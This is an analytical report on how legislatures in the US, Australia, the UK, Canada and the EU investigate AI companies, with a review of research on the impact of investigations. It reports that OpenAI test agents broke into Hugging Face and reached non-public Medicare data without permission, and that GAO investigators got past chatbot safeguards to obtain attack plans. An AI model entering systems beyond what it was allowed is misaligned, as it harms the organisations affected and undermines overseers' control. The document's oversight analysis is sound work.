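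SpaceXAI said its moderation varied by type of account and that it considered paid American accounts, like those GAO had used, less risky than free or foreign ones. This is an odd defence, since a terrorist in the United States can also pay for an account. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings and asked for more detail to reproduce them, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

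One company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and told the agency that about a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections to something less harmful. Walsh replied that the investigators had still obtained what they wanted. He was right for this purpose, because an attacker needs only one successful attempt, however many others are refused.

The tests are evidence that people can misuse AI. In each one, a person wanted a harmful plan and got a chatbot to help. At Hugging Face, by contrast, the agents carried out the attack without any person asking for it. Walsh told Cybernews that "this isn't AI coming for us." When he said the tests showed that the products were "not fully in the control of the companies", he was describing the companies' failure to stop users from getting around their safeguards, not a loss of control to the AI itself.

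To test for loss of control, GAO would have to give an agent a harmless task and see whether it entered computer systems without permission. GAO could start with accounts available to the public, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. GAO could not run such a model without the company's agreement or a new law.

### What happens to Hawley's investigation

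Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. Hassan is due to chair the Homeland Security Committee. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026) quotes a statement in which she promised that one of the committee's first hearings would examine AI's risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure, and that the committee would prioritize legislation. Her plans follow more closely from GAO's tests than from Hawley's questions about existential risk. If the committee keeps its 2025 rules, she will inherit Rand Paul's power to issue subpoenas alone.

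Hawley will lose his chairmanship at the same time. The Senate is a continuing body, so no law requires his investigation to end, but he will no longer be able to call a hearing or decide what the subcommittee investigates. The new chair can repeat his requests in a letter, replace them with a subpoena or drop them.

Andy Kim, the subcommittee's ranking Democrat, is an obvious candidate to succeed Hawley as chair, though the committee could reorganise its subcommittees. At the September hearing, Kim expressed concern about incidents that companies never report, which gives him a reason to continue the inquiry. If Kim becomes chair, Hawley becomes ranking member and the subcommittee keeps its present rules, Kim would need either Hawley's consent to subpoena OpenAI or a vote to override his objection. Hawley would find it hard to object to a subpoena for records he had requested himself.

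A new chair would also have a better answer to the complaint that a disaster subcommittee has no business investigating software. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, CBS News reported. The subcommittee's remit includes the census, and in June GAO had addressed its report *2030 Census* (2026) to Kim as the subcommittee's ranking member. Kim could start with the Census Bureau, which would have its own records of what the agents did.

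Any documents that OpenAI gave the subcommittee will stay with the Senate, though Hawley can keep the papers of his personal office. The Senate's standing rules make committee records its property, require committees to keep them separate from the chair's office files, and give every committee member access. Kim's or Hassan's staff could therefore read the documents without asking OpenAI again. Committees eventually send their files to the National Archives, where the public usually has to wait at least 20 years to see them, or 50 for some sensitive files.

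It is still unclear how much OpenAI gave Hawley, and the new majority may inherit little beyond his questions and the hearing record. Before January, he could publish OpenAI's replies, if there were any, and a list of what it refused to provide. That would save his successor weeks of work and show other companies that a change of majority does not end a request.

Richard Blumenthal may be more likely than Kim to take up the case. He sent OpenAI his own questions in September and is the senior Democrat on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose chair can issue subpoenas alone under the 2025 rules. He has already timed another inquiry to run past the handover. On 22 October he asked SpaceX for records about limits on Ukraine's use of its satellite services. On 24 November he complained that the company had produced none, set a new deadline of 4 January and warned that the subcommittee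 might take other steps, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Senate NVIDIA Hearing as 'Fake'* (2026). The new Congress begins on 3 January, so if his party has made him chair by the deadline, he will be able to subpoena SpaceX himself.

House committees have to start again in January, but the Democrats who questioned OpenAI will be in the majority there too. Delia Ramirez, who signed the July letter with Andy Ogles, is the ranking Democrat on the cybersecurity subcommittee, so she is a plausible choice for its chair.

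President Trump, who has resisted limits on AI, will still control the Justice Department, so a Democratic chair might well prefer a civil suit to a criminal contempt case.

### Proposals for the next Congress

As of 4 December, members of Congress had not agreed on an AI bill. The leading proposals included federal safety standards, mandatory incident reports, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and a "kill switch" that companies could use to stop their systems, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Some drafts had support from both parties.

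An incident reporting law would help investigators most if it covered tests inside a company. OpenAI's staff traced a security alert to its ExploitGym agents on 27 June. If a law had required a report within, say, three days, the government would have known 11 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A law that covered only damage to outsiders would have required nothing until after the attack. Neither law could make a company report something it had missed, and OpenAI did not notice the attack for a week.

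Continuous evaluation would produce test results for a committee to subpoena. Outside evaluators with regular access could test unreleased models for the tendencies seen in July. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. That is a good reason to start continuous evaluation before the next serious incident, though Purser's institute has an obvious interest in seeing it adopted.

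A kill switch alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could have stopped its tests in June, but staff advised that it did not have to. A law would also need to specify who must decide when to stop a system, and require a record of the decision. Investigators would then not have to reconstruct from messages who had kept the tests going.

All these proposals need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats align their bills with the White House's legislative framework of March 2026. The framework covers children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, according to the Associated Press's summary. None of these topics includes agents that escape from tests, so Democrats would have to persuade Trump to go well beyond the framework.

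The Senate can create a new committee on AI by its own vote, without the president's approval, though a disputed resolution might need the support of 60 senators. Lawmakers had not decided by early December whether to try to create one.

A single committee devoted to AI would have a permanent technical staff and a clear remit. On 3 December the Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about advanced chips reaching China, while Hassan was preparing her own hearings and Hawley's inquiry remained with a disaster subcommittee. A single committee could investigate everything from a company's chips to its safety tests. But committee chairs rarely like giving up jurisdiction, and an AI committee might come to promote the industry, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. Letting the existing committees keep their power to investigate AI would reduce that danger, though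 committees would duplicate some work.

The committee's powers would depend on the resolution creating it. If it could issue subpoenas, have staff take depositions and send bills to the Senate floor, the committee could question OpenAI's engineers in private and then write legislation itself. If it could only hold hearings, it would depend on voluntary witnesses, and Altman has already declined one invitation.

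## Inquiries in Australia, the United Kingdom, Canada and the European Union

Altman also turned down an invitation from Australia that autumn. Sarah Hanson-Young, a Greens senator who chairs an inquiry into AI and data centres, had written to ask him and Dario Amodei to testify in Canberra on 1 October, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies said the request had come too late. But on 6 October, six days after Hawley's hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a different Australian committee in Sydney and apologised.

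### Australia and the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model under evaluation got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI found out in August while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the company told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two weeks later. OpenAI said its agent had not obtained any personal health records.

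Kwon appeared before the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which the federal parliament had created on 20 August. The opposition had proposed the committee and the Labor government agreed. It had 12 members from both houses, including independents. Jo Briskey, a Labor MP, chaired it.

The committee's terms of reference cover 13 areas. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) lists national security, productivity, living standards, data sovereignty, copyright and the adequacy of existing laws among them, but not human extinction. Written submissions closed on 14 September. Ten days later Albanese disclosed the breach, and the committee, which had planned a general inquiry into AI policy, had to deal with an incident as well. The Senate inquiry that invited Altman had even less to do with catastrophic risk, since it was about the effects of AI and data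 centres on communities, industries, water and energy.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, but now thought it better to tell people early, even with partial information. He agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This was probably the most important admission of the day, because Australia's government had unknowingly been relying on a foreign company to investigate itself.

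He also said that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and that an alarm now went off if a model in training used the internet in a way it was not supposed to. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that this had let the company warn the New South Wales government of another break-in within 48 hours. OpenAI had by then informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Representative Casar had asked for such figures in August and had not received them.

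Kwon also told the Australians that the share of OpenAI's computing power used for alignment had "substantially increased" and was now a "low double-digit percentage". In 2024, when American senators asked about OpenAI's pledge to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety, the company said it stood by the pledge. Kwon's figure sounds like less than a fifth, and the earlier share must have been lower still. OpenAI could reply that the pledge covered all safety work over several years, while Kwon was talking about alignment alone. A committee with the company's computing records could check whether OpenAI had kept the pledge.

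Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified by video link with Jeffrey Bleich, the company's international envoy. Orr said that Anthropic had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. The committee had no independent way to check this. Executives from Microsoft and Google also attended, and representatives of the music industry focused on copyright. Andrew Hastie, an opposition MP, invited Kwon to give a 60-second pitch for AI to Australian parents and workers.

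All the reported testimony came from public sessions, and it is unclear whether the committee also heard evidence in private. It is also unclear whether the committee had invited Altman. Pearlman reported that Altman declined to appear in Sydney, but Stan had written a week earlier that the joint committee had not invited him, though the Senate inquiry had.

### What the Australian committee recommended

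On 12 October, less than a week after hearing Kwon, the committee wrote to Albanese with early advice. It wanted independent experts placed inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

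The second idea depends on companies wanting to train models in Australia. Government cybersecurity agencies had argued for allowing such training because it would give Australia access to leading systems and some influence over them. But OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would first need changes to copyright law, so Australia might have to make those changes before it could impose conditions on the companies.

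The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the inquiry's letter, and one senator's concern about interference. A committee chaired by a member of the governing party is always open to this suspicion. The government may simply have wanted advice it could accept quickly. On 10 November, the government announced that it would require frontier developers to give independent evaluators access and report incidents promptly, with a new safety regulator to enforce the rules.

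The government had also run its own urgent review of the OpenAI incident and accepted all 18 recommendations, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which relayed a Guardian report. One recommendation was to consider a new criminal offence for developers whose model causes harm after they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

The committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, came out in late November with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that the committee wanted evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems and activities. METR's reviewers had no such access at OpenAI, which chose the weeks they could study. The committee also proposed barring regulators from penalising a company using its mandatory reports of possible unauthorised activity,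 though they could still investigate the same events independently. Australia had lacked early reporting, and this protection would give companies less to fear from it.

Finally, the committee asked for a standing parliamentary committee on AI. An earlier committee had recommended much the same in 2025, according to Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*. Parliament of Australia's *Terms of reference* for another inquiry, by a Senate committee on adopting AI, listed bias, discrimination and error as the harms it should study. That committee finished in November 2024, but the Australian Government (2026) did not reply until 1 April 2026.

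### The Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987

Australian parliamentary committees usually invite witnesses, but they can summon people and documents if an invitation fails. A committee can't punish anyone itself, so it reports a refusal to its house, which decides whether the witness has committed an offence against the house.

Under Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, contempt is conduct that improperly interferes with the work of a house, a committee or a member, or that is intended or likely to do so. The house can either jail the offender for up to six months or impose a fine of up to A$5,000 on an individual or A$25,000 on a company. If it chooses jail, it must set out the details of the offence, and a court can then check whether the conduct could amount to contempt.

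OpenAI told Australians it was spending more than US$500,000 a day, about A$717,000, on reviewing its agents' past behaviour. The maximum fine for a company would cover about 50 minutes of that review. The threat of jail for executives matters far more than the fine, as it does with contempt in the United States.

In April 2024 Nick McKim, the Greens senator who chaired an Australian Senate inquiry into supermarket prices, told Woolworths chief executive Brad Banducci that he could face six months in jail for not answering a question about the company's return on equity. The Senate never held Banducci in contempt. The federal parliament last jailed anyone in 1955, when the House of Representatives sent a newspaper owner and a journalist to prison for three months for trying to intimidate an MP.

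Some of the act's other provisions could be more useful in an inquiry into AI. The act makes it a crime to pressure a witness or punish someone for testifying, which would protect an engineer who contradicted an employer. It also makes it a crime to disclose evidence that a committee took in private, unless the committee or its house has authorised the disclosure. Nobody can use parliamentary testimony in an Australian court to prove that a witness did something wrong, so Kwon could apologise without handing evidence to an Australian prosecutor. An American court would not have to follow that rule.

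An Australian committee's powers do not extend to someone who stays in California. It could summon OpenAI's Australian staff and demand records from any local subsidiary, but Kwon came because OpenAI wanted to repair its reputation and do business in the country.

### The United Kingdom: human rights and a forecast

On 14 September 2026 the UK Parliament's human rights committee, which has members from both the Commons and the Lords, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. It had examined discrimination, threats to privacy and whether people harmed by AI could get a remedy, none of which concerns catastrophic risk.

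But the Joint Committee on Human Rights also took evidence on where the technology might lead. It heard jointly from Ethan Mollick, an American business professor who studies how people use AI at work, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that people will not be able to control superintelligent machines. The chair said the committee would ask them to help it "gaze into the future". This question is relevant to human rights law because the right to life can require a government to protect people from dangers it knows about. A danger to everyone would surely qualify if the evidence for it were good enough, but the evidence is the difficulty, as it was for Hawley.

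Other British committees have dealt with extinction more directly. The Commons science committee opened an inquiry into the governance of AI on 20 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ended it in May 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. Parliament's opening notice listed biased algorithms, a lack of transparency and unexplained decisions as the concerns. Witnesses and the news changed the inquiry's subject while it was under way, and the committee's interim report in August 2023 listed 12 "challenges" for governments, the last of which was existential risk. The committee recommended that if AI might threaten human life, the rules on it should protect national security.

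In a February 2024 report on large language models, the House of Lords communications committee judged it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and highly likely that they would not within ten. It considered catastrophes that might kill thousands of people in the UK unlikely within three years, but could not rule them out.

The Lords committee deserves some credit for making a forecast that people can later check, which few legislators have done. Its view that existential risks were "highly likely" not to materialise within ten years is hard to reconcile with the estimate of Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who in 2026 put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. "Highly likely" might just leave room for a risk that size, but the committee clearly did not mean to alarm anyone. It also reported before the 2026 models existed,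 so its forecast should be revisited as the evidence changes.

### Persons, papers and records

Most Commons select committees have the power "to send for persons, papers and records", but they cannot enforce it themselves. A committee first invites a witness, and if the witness refuses, it can issue a formal summons. If the witness still refuses, the committee can only complain to the House, which may find the witness in contempt.

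The House of Commons has not fined anyone since 1666 or jailed a non-member since 1880. Its lawyers doubt that it could do either today, partly because a modern court would expect a fair trial. In 2019 the House found Dominic Cummings in contempt for refusing to give evidence to an inquiry into fake news, and passed a resolution admonishing him. Cummings had run the campaign to leave the European Union and became the prime minister's chief adviser a few months after the resolution.

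In 2022 the Commons privileges committee proposed making it a crime to ignore a summons without a reasonable excuse, with the courts deciding each case, but Parliament has not passed such a law. British committees therefore rely on the threat of embarrassment, which works fairly well on companies that care about their standing in the country. It should work best on Google DeepMind, whose headquarters are in London. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, works there, so a refusal from him would be much more awkward than one from Altman.

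### The Facebook documents of 2018

During its fake news inquiry, the Commons digital committee also made the boldest modern use of the power to send for papers. Its Conservative chair, Damian Collins, wanted to know how Facebook had handled users' data, and Mark Zuckerberg had repeatedly refused to testify.

Collins learned that a small American software company, Six4Three, was suing Facebook in California and had obtained many of Facebook's internal documents. A Californian judge had ordered the parties to keep them secret. In November 2018 Six4Three's founder, Ted Kramer, came to London on business. Collins sent a parliamentary officer to Kramer's hotel with an order to hand over the documents. When Kramer did not comply, officials escorted him to Parliament and warned him that he could face a fine or jail, and he gave them the files.

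On 5 December Collins published about 250 pages, including emails in which Facebook staff discussed giving some companies special access to users' data and cutting off competitors. In one, Zuckerberg approved blocking the video app Vine from a feature that let its users find their Facebook friends. Facebook said that Six4Three had chosen the documents to present a misleading picture, and that companies often discuss ideas they don't carry out. Both points may be true, but the emails revealed discussions and decisions by executives that the company's representatives had not volunteered in months of hearings.

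Parliament got the documents from Kramer, an opponent of Facebook, although people often say it seized them from the company. Kramer was in London and believed the threat of jail. A better-advised witness might have called a lawyer and flown home, since the House had not jailed anyone like him for 138 years. Kramer later had to explain his actions to the Californian judge.

A committee investigating an AI company could use the same approach with a visiting former employee, a contractor or a party to a lawsuit. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, for example, may obtain the company's internal records. But taking papers that a court in another country has sealed puts the witness in a very unfair position, and it can make judges and companies more reluctant to share such papers. It would be better to ask the court to release them first.

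### Canada and an open-ended summons

In February 2024 Yoshua Bengio warned the industry committee of Canada's House of Commons about loss of control of AI. He said that AI with human-level or greater abilities could arrive within two decades, perhaps within a few years, and that governments were not ready. He urged the committee to pass a government bill on AI quickly and improve it later.

The bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, mostly addressed more ordinary harms, such as injury, economic loss and biased decisions by "high-impact" systems. The committee was still studying the larger package that contained it when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and the bill lapsed. Bengio's testimony therefore led to no recommendation on superintelligence. The Commons ethics committee took up AI and its regulation in late 2025, but it is unclear whether it has recommended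 anything on loss of control.

The same ethics committee had already tried to get testimony from witnesses abroad. In May 2019 it hosted legislators from about a dozen countries in Ottawa for joint hearings on privacy and disinformation. It summoned Zuckerberg and Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, but neither came. Facebook sent two less senior employees instead, including its head of public policy in Canada.

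The committee had no power over Zuckerberg while he was in California, so it voted for an open-ended summons that would require him and Sandberg to appear when they next entered Canada. If they ignored it, the committee could ask the House to hold them in contempt. The summons had little practical effect because Parliament dissolved for an election that September, which ended the committee.

The threat is more serious for a witness in Canada. The House can order a witness to stand at the bar, a brass rod at the entrance to the chamber, and can in theory jail them until the end of the session. In 1913 it jailed R. C. Miller, a businessman who refused to answer a committee's questions about payments. It did not call another private citizen to the bar until April 2024, when MPs reprimanded and questioned Kristian Firth, a contractor who had refused to answer some questions about a costly government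 app.

An AI executive can avoid all this by staying in their home country, but the chief executive of a global company needs to travel, and an unresolved summons brings bad publicity in each country that issues one. Facebook evidently found these drawbacks acceptable in 2019.

### The European Parliament and the Commission

Zuckerberg did go to Brussels in May 2018 to meet leaders of the European Parliament. They asked all their questions first, and he used the remaining time to answer the ones he chose. Several members complained, but they had no power to make him stay or answer.

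The European Parliament's formal power to investigate comes from Article 226 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A quarter of its members (currently 180 of 720) can request a temporary committee of inquiry. The committee may examine alleged breaches of EU law or maladministration in implementing it, but not facts already before a court. A 1995 agreement between the EU's institutions further limits these inquiries to failures by EU bodies, national authorities and others empowered by EU law to implement it.

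These limits follow from the inquiries' purpose. Member states largely carry out EU law, and the treaty lets the Parliament check whether they and the Commission, the EU's executive, are doing so. After Volkswagen admitted cheating on emissions tests, a committee of inquiry spent 2016 and early 2017 investigating why regulators had not caught it. The committee found that the Commission and national governments had neglected their duties for years, but it did not have to decide whether Volkswagen had broken the law.

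A European Parliament committee of inquiry can ask a company's managers to testify, but it can't summon them, put them under oath or penalise a refusal. In 2012 the Parliament proposed a regulation that would have given its inquiries stronger powers, but it needs the consent of both the Commission and the Council, where national governments sit, and they have not given it. Both have an interest in refusing because they are the bodies that these inquiries investigate.

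The Parliament does not appear to have opened an Article 226 inquiry into AI by December 2026. A group of its members follows how the Commission applies the EU's AI Act, but the group has no investigative powers of its own. An Article 226 inquiry could examine whether the Commission had neglected its duties under the act. It could investigate whether AI might end humanity only if it could connect the question to a failure to apply existing law.

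The Commission itself has much stronger powers, which took effect in August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. If the documents aren't enough, it can evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the model and its source code. This lets it obtain new test results, whereas a congressional subpoena can obtain only what already exists. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

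A company that refuses, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in sales, the maximum would be €600 million. Most foreign developers must also appoint a representative in the EU, so the Commission can reach them without an executive visiting. An official code of practice under the act lists loss of control among the risks that the most advanced developers should assess.

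The act generally excludes models that companies use only for research or development before putting them on the market. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never for sale, so the Commission probably could not demand to test it. The Commission would have a stronger case for testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and was already public, if OpenAI offered it in the EU.

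The Commission also investigates as a regulator. It can compel evidence, but it need not hold public hearings and generally has to protect business secrets, so citizens may learn little. The European Parliament debates in public but cannot compel evidence. Hawley's subcommittee could in principle have combined public debate with compelled evidence, but it would have had to issue a subpoena.

### The geoengineering inquiry of 2009–2010

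Legislatures with no authority abroad can still divide the work of an inquiry. The US House and UK Commons science committees did this for geoengineering, which means deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate. One proposal is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Nobody had tried it at scale, so the committees were studying a danger that had not yet occurred and would cross borders.

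Bart Gordon, a Tennessee Democrat, and Phil Willis, a British Liberal Democrat, chaired the two committees and agreed in 2009 to coordinate their inquiries. They did not form a joint committee, which would have needed new rules in both countries. The Americans concentrated on the science and on what research to fund, and the British on regulation. Each committee could use the other's published evidence.

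Gordon's committee held three hearings between November 2009 and March 2010. The British committee published its report on 18 March, and Willis presented its conclusions to the Americans by video link the same day. His committee wanted international rules and thought the United Nations was the best place to develop them, but it opposed a short-term ban on testing ways to reflect sunlight. Gordon published his own report on research that October and asked GAO to study what federal agencies were already doing.

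The arrangement was quick and inexpensive, and neither committee had to cover the whole subject. It was also fragile because it depended on Willis, who left the Commons at the May 2010 election, and Gordon, who left Congress the following January. It did not test either committee's legal powers, because the witnesses were mostly scientists and officials who were glad to talk, and no company had a reason to hide its records.

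An inquiry into AI agents would need that cooperation more, because each legislature has access to different evidence. An American committee can subpoena OpenAI. A British one can question Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, whose records Congress can only request. Australian MPs can ask the agency that runs Medicare's systems what the agent did in them. If each committee published its evidence, investigators could compare a company's account with those of its victims on several continents.

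Confidential evidence would be harder to share, because each committee has its own secrecy rules and would have to trust the others not to leak. The chairs should agree on terms for sharing it before they request the documents, while companies can still object to the terms. They should also agree on definitions and dates, so that OpenAI could not give each country a slightly different count of its incidents.

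The table shows what each body could require without help from another country.

| Body | Companies and people in its territory | Foreign companies and executives | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Parliament | Can summon witnesses and documents | Can reach local staff, subsidiaries and visitors, but in practice nobody abroad | Up to six months in jail, or a fine of A$5,000 for a person or A$25,000 for a company |
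| UK House of Commons | Can summon witnesses and documents | Same limits as Australia | Public reprimand; jail only in theory |
| Canadian House of Commons | Can summon witnesses and documents | Same limits; a summons can wait for a visit while the Parliament lasts | Reprimand at the bar; jail until the session ends, last used in 1913 |
| European Parliament committee of inquiry | Can invite companies, but not compel them | Can invite them, but not compel them | None |
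| European Commission under the AI Act | Can demand documents and test general-purpose models offered in the EU | Same powers if the company offers its model in the EU | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

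## Whether investigations change laws and reduce risk

Evidence obtained through a Senate subpoena or a European Commission demand reduces risk only if someone acts on it. Carl Levin, who led Senate investigations for years, and Elise Bean, his staff director, proposed judging an investigation by its quality, bipartisanship, credibility and effects on policy in *Defining Congressional Oversight and Measuring Its Effectiveness* (2021). Most systematic research on policy effects concerns investigations of the government, so it applies only partly to investigations of companies such as OpenAI.

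### Light's 100 investigations

Paul Light, a professor of public service at New York University, spent more than seven years studying 100 investigations that Congress and presidents carried out between 1945 and 2012. He picked the ones he considered most significant, using scholarly lists, press coverage and committee records. He searched the historical record for any response to each one, such as a law, a bill, an executive order or a reform inside an agency, and gave it a score from 1 to 4 (Light, 2013, *Investigations Done Right and Wrong*).

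| Impact | Number of investigations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal (4) | 16 | Watergate, car safety, Enron |
| A fair amount (3) | 24 | Tobacco, the *Challenger* accident, the Year 2000 problem |
| Some (2) | 31 | Iran-Contra, rigged quiz shows, the Gulf oil spill |
| Little or none (1) | 29 | Three Mile Island, the *Columbia* accident, mine safety |

Of the 100 investigations Light chose for their historical significance, 40 had at least a fair amount of impact. A routine inquiry would probably have less impact.

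Light also rated each investigation on 11 qualities, including its length, thoroughness, visibility and freedom to follow leads. Three-quarters of the investigations with the highest totals had at least a fair amount of impact, compared with 43 per cent of the middle group and none of the lowest. The quality that mattered most was durability, by which he meant keeping an investigation and its findings alive until somebody could act on them. Forty-three per cent of the most durable investigations had a great deal of impact, compared with none of the least durable.

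In the same paper, Light found that commissions were about twice as likely as other bodies to have a great deal of impact (25 per cent against 13), and that inquiries into personal misconduct rarely achieved much. In the opening chapter of his book, Brookings' *Introducing the Search for Answers* (2013), he instead singled out two choices, trying to repair the failure at hand and finding facts rather than assigning blame. On that advice, senators should spend more time on why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue in June 2026 and less on whether Sam Altman was reckless.

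Light chose the cases, judged their quality and scored their impact himself, so a high opinion of a famous inquiry could have raised all its ratings. Durability is also nearly the same thing as impact. With more than 30 measures and only 100 cases, some measures will seem to predict success by chance.

't Hart (2016) admired Light's *Government by Investigation* but called its choice of cases partly subjective. He also noted that Light had not examined how the targets of investigations behaved. This is a serious gap for studying investigations of companies, which can stall, lobby and settle.

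Light's scores depend heavily on judgement. Light put Three Mile Island in the lowest group, although Congress raised the maximum fine for a safety violation twentyfold within 15 months. Another scholar could easily have given it a 3. The scores also measure the response to an investigation rather than any reduction in danger. The lifeboat rule that followed the *Titanic* would count as impact, even though it may have helped to capsize the *Eastland*.

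### What Mayhew, Kriner and Schickler measured

David Mayhew, a political scientist at Yale, studied how often Congress investigates, not what its investigations achieve. According to Smith (1992), in *Book Review*, Mayhew counted 31 investigations of the executive branch between 1946 and 1990 that made the front page of the New York Times on at least 20 days. They were about as common when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency as when control was divided. Smith objected that Congress may be unable to resist investigating the most sensational scandals whoever is in power, so a wider sample might give a different result.

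Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler, cited in Brookings (2021), found that between 1898 and 2014 House committees investigated the executive branch more aggressively when the other party held the presidency. Democratic chairs may therefore spend much of 2027 investigating the Trump administration, leaving less time for OpenAI. Divided government need not make their work less effective, though. In Light's sample, 47 per cent of investigations under divided government had at least a fair amount of impact, against 36 per cent under unified government.

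Kriner and Schickler (2014), in *Investigating the President*, identified 3,507 hearings on alleged misconduct in the executive branch between 1953 and 2006. They estimated that 20 extra days of such hearings in a month lowered the president's approval rating by about 2.5 percentage points.

An unpopular president may attract more investigations, which would make the hearings look more harmful to his popularity than they are. To allow for this, Kriner and Schickler predicted the number of hearing days from the number of days Congress was in session, and used the prediction instead of the actual number. The method works only if the congressional calendar does not affect a president's popularity except through the hearings. This is debatable because Congress does many other things while in session.

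Their experiment avoids the problem. In April 2011 they surveyed 1,167 Americans online and showed most of them a mock news story accusing the Obama administration of abusing its powers over greenhouse gases. In the group that saw no accusation, 48 per cent approved of Obama. Approval was 8 points lower among people who read that a Democratic-led Senate committee was investigating, and 5.5 points lower among those who read that a Republican-led House committee was, though the second difference was only borderline significant. When the story attributed the same accusation to "some political observers", approval hardly changed. The sample was young and included few Republicans, but the results suggest that attributing an accusation to a committee makes it more believable.

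The Monkey Cage's *What can House Democrats accomplish with their new oversight and investigative powers?* (2018), by Kriner and Schickler, describes three ways an investigation can change policy. An investigation can affect popularity, lead Congress to pass a law, or prompt a president to make concessions to avoid one. President Ford made such a concession in 1976, when he banned political assassinations by executive order after a Senate committee had exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies. Kriner and Schickler considered support from both parties critical where investigations did lead to laws. Light found that bipartisan investigations had more impact overall but attracted less publicity.

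### From government to companies

The precedents apply best to AI where investigations led to legislation, since Congress passes a law on AI by the same procedure as a law on spying. Light's list includes several investigations that concerned private industry at least as much as government. Car safety and Enron are in his highest group, and tobacco, prescription drugs and steroids in baseball are in the next. Quiz shows, the Gulf oil spill and mine safety ranked lower. These rankings are encouraging, but the sample is small and Light selected it.

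A company under investigation may also adopt safety measures voluntarily to head off stricter ones, but it can drop them when attention moves elsewhere. Congress has less power over a company than over an agency, whose budget it sets and whose leaders the Senate confirms.

The approval ratings have no close equivalent. Investors' reactions might be one, but the evidence on them conflicts. The University of Arkansas' *Companies Benefit From Giving Congressional Testimony, Study Finds* describes research in which investors responded well to testimony by Fortune 500 companies. According to Walton College's *How Investors React to Congressional Testimony*, hostile questioning of a high-status witness helped the company, perhaps because investors looked into the dispute and were reassured. But *A source of new information?*, a study of 99 listed companies that testified in 117 hearings between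 2000 and 2005, found that share prices fell, especially after Senate hearings. These results don't show whether the companies became safer.

Tobacco is probably the best example of what a congressional investigation can do to an industry. In the 1990s Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, questioned tobacco executives and released thousands of pages of their internal documents. Congress passed no tobacco law the year of the hearings, but state attorneys general sued the companies and won a settlement of more than $200 billion that also limited advertising. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco 15 years after the hearings.

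The documents helped people with other legal powers long before Congress acted. The same could happen if a committee published OpenAI's records, since California, the Federal Trade Commission and private plaintiffs already have cases or inquiries. But if the researchers who expect dangerous AI within a decade are right, a law that took 15 years would come after dangerous AI had arrived.

### Whether Congress acts only after deaths

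Congress does not always wait for a technology to kill someone before legislating, though people often say it does. It passed the two Year 2000 laws before the failures were due, and it passed a law after Three Mile Island even though the accident did little physical harm to the public. The *Titanic* and the 737 MAX do fit the common view. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act followed more than 100,000 deaths, but the United States had caused them deliberately in war, and senators were mainly deciding who should control the bomb. Recombinant DNA had killed no one by 1977, and Congress passed no law on it that year, but reassuring evidence probably did more than the lack of victims to stop the bills.

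Deaths are not always enough to change the law, either. Light describes how the car and cigarette industries held off action for decades while their products killed enormous numbers of Americans. The Senate began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, but Congress did not tighten drug testing until 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe.

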